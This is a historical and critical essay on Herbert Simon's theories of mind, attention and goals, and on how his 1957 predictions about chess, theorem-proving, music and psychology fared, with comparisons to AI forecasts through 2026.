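Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis "could indeed be false". Whether it could be false depends on how strictly one defines a symbol. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who argued that if every signal counts as a symbol, sufficiency is a given for anyone who isn't "a dualist or some other sort of mystic". A computer can in principle simulate any process that can be described digitally. Necessity follows just as easily, since every brain has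 signals. The lecture's definition is stricter, but Newell and Simon were pleased to find rival psychological theories so vague that they could easily restate them in terms of information processing. They counted the lack of serious rivals as evidence for the hypothesis. If rival theories can be restated in its terms that easily, it is difficult to say what finding about the brain would count against it.

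The philosopher John Searle attacked the sufficiency claim in 1980. Unlike Dreyfus, who doubted that the programs would perform, Searle supposed, for the sake of argument, that they performed perfectly. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and receiving questions in Chinese. The man follows rules written in English for matching the characters with other characters, and sends out answers that a native speaker would accept. Because the man understands none of the Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

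Simon replied in a footnote that Searle's room has no windows. He pointed to a program by Laurent Siklóssy that learned to describe pictures in a foreign language by comparing sentences with scenes, and so connected words with their meanings. Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt expanded the reply in "A Chinese Room that Understands" (2002), arguing that the tests for understanding in people should also apply to computers, and that existing programs already passed some of them.

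Siklóssy's program had little contact with the outside world, though, because its pictures arrived already converted into lists of symbols. It matched symbols with symbols, much like the man in the room. Searle had also anticipated the objection, replying that a camera connected to the room would only give the man more characters he can't read. Simon had a stronger defense in the wording of the hypothesis, which is about intelligent action. Searle grants that the room gives intelligent answers, so his argument, even if it is correct, doesn't refute that claim. It does count against Simon's further belief that such a system literally thinks and understands.

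### Attention

A system that can do only a little at a time must choose what to attend to, and Simon applied this idea to organisations in a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the line that made it famous: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Simon began with his neighbours, who had bought their daughter two rabbits at Easter and soon had a great many. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so more information leaves less attention. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) sees this shift in focus from the supply of information to the demand on attention as Simon's main contribution.

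By Simon's test, a new computer or department reduces everyone else's information load only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. *Information and Attention*, a 2025 commentary, shortens this to "Listen and Think More, Talk Less".

For example, a manager who gets 60 reports a day and spends four minutes on each reads for four hours. A faster network that brings in 30 more reports fails the test because it adds two hours of reading. A second system reads all 60, deals with the routine ones, and sends her six reports and a summary that takes 16 minutes to read, which cuts her reading to 40 minutes. But if she doesn't trust the system and still reads every report, the summary lengthens her reading to four hours and 16 minutes.

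The test is still good for office software, but it measures only the quantity of information. A filter can easily pass even if it discards the one report that mattered. The filter's designer has to know what the manager cares about, and Simon did not think information could determine that.

### Where goals come from

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), and still in 1996, Simon held that no "ought" follows from an "is". Scientists may establish how many deaths a stricter limit on car exhaust would prevent and what it would cost, but nobody can decide whether saving those lives is worth the cost without making a value judgment.

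He thought facts settled more political questions than people supposed. Simon (1983), in *Scientific Literacy as a Goal in a High-Technology Society*, gives the example of Russia and China, which had tried to create citizens who would work hard without extra reward. He thought these countries later changed their economic policies far less because of new values than because of new beliefs about how people behave. But every decision still rests on some value. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, also from 1983, he called reason "a gun for hire" because it can serve any goal, good or bad.

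A decision system must therefore get its ultimate values from outside its own reasoning. Simon thought people get some goals, such as food and sleep, from their bodies and many of the rest from other people. Employees, for example, come to identify with their organisation and adopt its aims. Simon later gave this an evolutionary explanation. People who readily accept advice do better than those who have to learn everything from their own experience. A group can "tax" this docility by teaching its members to do things that benefit only the group, and docile people still do better than others as long as the tax is smaller than the benefit of being docile. This explains how people acquire loyalties but doesn't imply that the loyalties are good, and Simon's example of their strength was ethnic conflict.

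People have many goals at once, and something must determine which one gets their attention. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained in 1963 that programs had no emotions and pursued one purpose at a time. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) answers with two mechanisms. The first ends work on a goal when the person has achieved it, done well enough, run out of time or tried everything, so that work on the next goal in the queue can begin.

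A queue works only while nothing is urgent. An animal that finishes its meal before responding to a predator is likely to be killed. Simon's second mechanism is therefore an interrupt. Part of the mind monitors for urgent needs while the rest works, and when it detects one, it sets the current goal aside and starts another. He identified this with emotion. A sudden noise, severe hunger or an alarming memory can set it off. Learning changes the response, as when a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice both the interruptions and the agitation fade.

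The theory is convincing about fear and alarm but much less convincing about grief, which may keep interrupting people for months when nothing urgent needs doing. Simon conceded that it probably did not cover the intense feelings people have when listening to music, and he said little about what emotions feel like.

### Computers, power and human uniqueness

Simon discussed the social dangers of computers in "What Computers Mean for Man and Society" (1977). Pylyshyn and Bannon reprint it in *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*, directly after an essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist whose program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist.

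Simon argued that a technology available to both sides of a conflict can help either one. Computers make it easier to collect credit records on everyone, but also to audit those records and trace false entries to their source. He wanted strong protection for data banks, but he thought a lack of files had never held tyrants back, and said that the Nazis had managed without any mechanised data processing. He was wrong about the Nazis, because German officials used punched-card machines to process the censuses of 1933 and 1939, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the deportations. His point about auditing is sound where citizens have courts and a right to see their files, but a government that controls both the files and the courts has little reason to allow audits.

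Weizenbaum thought the problem was more basic than misuse. In Time's *The Age of Miracle Chips*, he argued that dependence on computers had already become irreversible and left people frighteningly vulnerable, and that back-up systems would deal only with breakdowns. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he had argued that people should not hand some decisions to computers, even if computers could make them, because those decisions call for wisdom that comes from living a human life. He also returned to Simon's ant and objected to a science of man that left out so much of the person.

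Simon didn't think people needed to be unique to matter. In *Prometheus or Pandora*, Simon (1981) called the belief that man alone can think one of man's "last and most cherished illusions", and said that the computer could also show people how to live in harmony with nature. He had made the same connection in 1977, when he said that computers threatened an ethic that set people apart from the rest of nature, and that he preferred one that counted them as part of it. This answers the fear of losing a special status, but not the objection of Weizenbaum, who could have agreed that machines think and still not wanted one as a judge.

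Neither the book's account of symbol systems nor the Turing lecture treats machines with goals of their own as a danger. Simon describes symbol systems as goal-seeking and "usually enlisted in the service of the larger systems" that contain them. Newell and Simon looked forward to computers as "our agents", able to handle the full contingencies of the world by themselves, and did not ask what would happen if an agent's goals differed from its owner's. The 1967 paper explains how an urgent need can push an assigned task aside, but Simon said it concerned human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers.

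Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that people who give a fast machine a purpose should be sure it is the one they really want. Simon's own theory gave him grounds to take this warning seriously. If reason can serve any goal, a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving its goals, but the goals themselves will not necessarily be better.

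## How the forecasts fared and how Simon defended them

Simon defended his four 1957 predictions for the rest of his life. In a 1994 *Omni* interview with Doug Stewart, he said that all but the chess prediction had come true within the predicted ten years. He said he had been off "by a factor of four" on chess, because a machine would need forty years. That pointed to 1997, which turned out to be the right year. His claim that the other three predictions came true on time is harder to accept.

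### Chess

The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 was meant to play like a person. It had goals, such as keeping the king safe, and considered only moves that served one of them. It played badly. Dreyfus reports that it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Simon told Stewart that the novice was "a pretty bright one." Hans Berliner, a chess expert who later earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, had read about the program. In a memoir reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing at the prediction because he saw nothing in the program that resembled master play.

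Simon and George Baylor had more success in the 1960s with MATER, a program that looked only for forced checkmates. It found most of the brilliant combinations in the chess books without ever examining more than 100 possibilities. Dreyfus pointed out that it relied on giving check at every move, which leaves the opponent far fewer replies than most chess positions allow.

When the ten years ended in November 1967, the leading chess program was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. It had won a tournament game against a human and beaten Dreyfus, who had written two years earlier that no program could play even amateur chess. But it played at the level of an average club player, far below the world champion.

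IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline Simon had predicted. According to Scientific American, no machine had previously won a six-game match against a reigning champion.

The chess prediction also came true in a way Simon had not expected, because he thought a machine would win by choosing moves as masters do. In his mid-1980s lecture *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, he explained that a grandmaster knows 50,000 or so patterns, each linked to advice such as putting a rook on an open file. This is how one master can play fifty weaker opponents at ten seconds a move, and why a master examines only about 100 lines of play even in a hard position. Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, reported Simon telling an audience that the best programs of the time examined half a million to a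 million possibilities before each move. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second.

Simon still gave much of the credit to knowledge, as he and Toshinori Munakata argued in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996. If the machine follows four or five continuations at each turn, doubling its speed lets it look further ahead by about half of one player's move. Yet every grandmaster who watched saw a change in the quality of its play, which Simon and Munakata attributed to a large library of openings, better judgement of positions and an ability to adjust the value of pieces to the kind of position.

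This is a good explanation of one year's improvement, but it doesn't explain how Deep Blue came to be near Kasparov's level. Its chess knowledge would not have been enough to challenge him without the ability to search 200 million positions a second. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote this in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* and conclude that Simon predicted that a computer would win, but not how it would do so.

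Later programs fit Simon's views better. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind built in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program, and beat it, because a neural network directed the search to promising moves. This showed that recognition can replace most of the search, as Simon had always said, although AlphaZero learned its patterns without human masters.

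Simon gave two excuses for getting the date wrong. He told Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. In remarks that *Astrobiology Magazine* compiled in 2003, he said the machines of the time were too slow. The second excuse is better, but it weakens the 1957 argument that heuristics would make most of the searching unnecessary.

### Theorems and laws

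A reasonable test of an "important" theorem is whether mathematicians wanted the result before the machine produced it. No machine result from before 1967 passes. The most celebrated candidate was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbooks usually prove this by drawing a line down the middle of the triangle, whereas the program in effect compared the triangle with its own mirror image. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300, and the theorem itself is older.

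In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The theorem was new but minor, and people had formulated the conjecture.

Simon's prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem came true in 2026, 59 years after its deadline. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI found the statement as well as the proof, as Simon's wording required. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that a week later Anthropic's model Claude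 settled that problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Simon's own favourite example of machine discovery was a different kind of thing. BACON, which he developed with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, looked for laws in data. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. Given the planets' distances from the sun (D) and the times they take to go round it (P), it proceeded as follows, with both measured here relative to the Earth's:

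| Planet | D | P | P/D | P/D² | (P/D) × (P/D²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

A planet's orbital period P rises with its distance D from the sun, so the program BACON divides P by D. P/D still rises with distance, so BACON divides by D again. The new ratio, P/D², falls as P/D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets P²/D³. This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

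Kepler took ten years to find the law that BACON found in less than a minute. The comparison is unfair to Kepler, who had to work out which quantities were worth relating, while BACON's developers gave it the right two columns of data. Simon conceded in the lecture that BACON had not yet discovered "anything truly new". A law of this kind also differs from a theorem in that observing another planet could disprove it.

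### Music

Simon's evidence on music was the *ILLIAC Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, both from the University of Illinois. He asked Stewart what was subjective about judging them, since he had played records of both to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and they had told him they found the music aesthetically interesting.

Hiding the composer was good practice, but Simon chose the musicians and questioned them himself. People can also be interested by music they don't much like, and the prediction was that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value". The judge he cited in the 1957 speech had already given the same verdict as the musicians on the ILLIAC's music, so if that verdict is enough, the prediction had come true before Simon made it.

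Stronger evidence came in 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece in the style of Bach by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence. They thought it was real Bach and that a professor's imitation was the computer's work. This shows that a machine could write pastiche that convinced listeners, if not critics. Simon never said which critics he meant, or how many, so nobody can say exactly when they accepted computer music, but it was certainly after 1967.

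### Psychology

Of the four predictions, the one about psychology led to the best science. Around 1960 Edward Feigenbaum, working with Simon, wrote EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a model of how people memorise nonsense syllables. It sorted each syllable through a branching series of tests on its letters, and added a new test whenever it confused two syllables. New material could therefore interfere with old, as it does in people, so the model predicted mistakes as well as successes.

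Newell and Simon continued to compare their problem-solving programs, line by line, with verbal protocols, the transcripts of people thinking aloud. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* describes the resulting book, *Human Problem Solving* (1972), as massive and highly influential. The programs did not always match the transcripts. Dreyfus cites a student who went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS could not do. Newell and Simon proposed giving the program a little hindsight, and Dreyfus accused them of adding epicycles, as astronomers had done to preserve Ptolemy's system. He had a point, but the method also deserves some credit, because a vaguer theory would have fitted the student's behaviour without anyone noticing that something was missing.

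Other psychologists were slow to follow. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance, and by 1969 the centre had still not simulated any thinking. Simon recalled that even at Carnegie, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers". This changed in the 1970s as computers became easier to access. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Life of the Mind* credits Simon's protocols and models with helping to return the field to the study of mind.

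By the 1980s many cognitive psychologists described thinking as information processing, which partly fulfils the looser half of the prediction. But most theories in psychology as a whole never took the form of programs, or of statements about programs. Simon told Stewart that one could "quibble about the word most". Without that word, though, the prediction is only that some psychologists would write programs, which Simon was already doing.

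### Dreyfus

Dreyfus attributed all this to a pattern of early success followed by stagnation in AI research. He found the pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, and compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus's argument is clearest in chess. A player whose protocol Newell and Simon had published begins by noticing that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. He argued that checking every piece in turn would take too long, and that a player with a fast unconscious search would have no obvious reason to switch to a slow conscious one. He concluded that people first "zero in" on what matters through a marginal awareness of the whole board, and that this awareness doesn't follow rules. He expected digital computers to do well where rules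 are explicit and simple, badly at chess, and hopelessly at everyday language.

Simon answered that noticing is recognition, which is a mechanical process. He and his colleagues wrote a small program that started with the biggest piece near the centre, moved to a piece that it attacked or defended, and carried on from there. It soon covered all the important squares, much as grandmasters' eyes do. He also complained of a double standard, saying that people who are shown a computer that plays good chess ask, "But can it do hopscotch?" Seymour Papert of MIT replied at greater length. The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces Papert's defence of Simon against "defamatory charges" and his view that Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess was confused.

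Papert and Simon were right about chess. Digital computers beat the champion without any marginal awareness, and the neural networks that now handle everyday language also run on digital computers. Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day. Researchers never managed to write down enough rules to reproduce what people notice, and progress came when they stopped trying. In *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's Artificial Alchemy*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh treat Dreyfus's paper as a forecast. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the paper he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

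### Slow progress and the question of learning

Simon told Stewart that AI's disappointing record was a myth started by Dreyfus, and that the amount of published research showed steady progress. Publication volume is a weak measure, since a field can publish a great deal without making progress. Simon had been franker in the lecture, where he conceded that practical applications had grown slowly and gave reasons.

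One was hardware, since large programs were unrealistic until memory became cheap. Simon did not think new kinds of computer were critical to AI's ideas, "except possibly" for recognising sights and sounds. They mattered more than he expected, because the neural networks behind later progress depend on processors that do thousands of calculations at once.

He also blamed sceptics, saying they had made it harder to raise money, discouraged able students and drawn researchers into debates. This is less convincing, because five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation by 1964, according to figures Dreyfus cites, and the work still stalled.

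His third reason was that perception and movement had proved harder than reasoning. Mammals' senses and limbs had evolved over 400 million years, he said, but the parts of the brain used for abstract thought over only a couple of million. He added that this should not have been a surprise, "although in fact it was". In 1960 he had already rightly expected eyes, hands and legs to be automated last, but he badly underestimated how far they would lag behind.

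He was more clearly wrong about learning. In "Why Should Machines Learn?" (1983), he pointed out that people take years or decades to learn anything difficult, and each person has to start from the beginning, while a computer can copy a finished program in moments. He therefore thought it was usually better to program knowledge into a machine than to have the machine learn it, except in models of human learning and programs that discover things.

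This assumes that somebody can write the knowledge down, and nobody could do that for recognising a face or following a conversation. Later systems learned such skills by adjusting huge numbers of numerical settings until their answers fitted the examples. Simon's point about copying then became a strong argument for learning, because a company can spend a fortune training one model and copy it for everybody. His own view had changed a lot by 1997, when he and Munakata wrote that human programming "cannot do the job" of supplying new patterns and gave learning a high priority.

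### Any work, in 1985 and in 2026

The deadline for Simon's forecast that machines would be capable of any human work had passed by 1985. By then firms were using expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules of thumb to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers and was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Simon said in 1983 that it was "much easier to automate a college professor" than a bulldozer operator, though nobody had automated either job.

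In 2026 the office half of the forecast is much closer to being true. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This is highly skilled work, though the agents still fail to complete more than half of it without help.

Automation of physical work lags for the reason Simon gave, that machines need a smooth environment. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure.

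The use of AI has lagged far behind its capability. In the 1980s Simon was already recommending CADUCEUS, a program for diagnosing internal diseases, as a consultant on difficult cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but a physician must still approve the prescriptions for each of the first 100 patients.

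### "A highly successful exercise in futurology"

Simon thought that only experience could show what machines can do. In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) argued that AI is an empirical science in which programs serve as both theories and experiments. "The moment of truth is a running program," he wrote. He also held that heuristic search, the method humans use, was essential for ill-structured problems. His principle about running programs has held up better than his claim about heuristic search. The principle also counts against forecasts that give dates, because a running program proves that something is possible but does not show when the next advance will come.

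In a 1998 email to Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn."

None of Simon's four predictions had come true by November 1967 as he had worded them. His count of three successes out of four depends on softer wording. By 1994 he had changed "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" to proving a significant one, without giving an example, and "considerable aesthetic value" to aesthetic interest.

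Simon was much more accurate about what would eventually happen than about when. Machines did win at chess and prove important theorems, and anyone who said in 1957 that they never would was more wrong than he was. But a forecaster who expected all of it eventually and none of it by 1967 would have been far more accurate than Simon. The part about "the same reasons" is the hardest to defend, because he had counted on heuristics borrowed from people, and machines succeeded mostly through other methods.

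Berliner remembers Simon giving a different defence, that such predictions were important because they motivated a field to pursue its goals. Simon mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight, but those drawings, unlike Simon's chess prediction, set no date. This defence also seems inconsistent with Simon's explanation that the chess prediction missed its date because the extra effort never came.

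### Simon as a warning

Writers who think AI is overhyped often quote Simon, and their criticism of his dates is fair. But his forecasts are poor evidence of what experts in general believed. Muehlhauser found that the best-known forecasts come from a few optimists, and that some of the quotations are unreliable. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. People who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked "Will I live so long?" when John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade him to share their optimism in 1961.

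In the first survey of specialists, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, said more than 50 years. Machines had not reached that level by 2022, as the largest group predicted, but its forecast is rarely quoted.

Collections of past forecasts have the same weakness. About 70% of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed, so an average of the sample mostly reflects whose forecasts were easy to find.

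Recent forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, missed by the most. Todd, more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Company leaders, who like Simon were forecasting their own work, were slightly too optimistic. These were short-range forecasts of things people were already measuring, so they don't justify Simon's ten-year guess, which he based on a handful of programs.

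Current forecasts of the broader goal differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that those results helped persuade him that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Even if Patel is right, machines will have taken seventy years to match the brain's problem-solving, which Simon in 1960 expected within ten.
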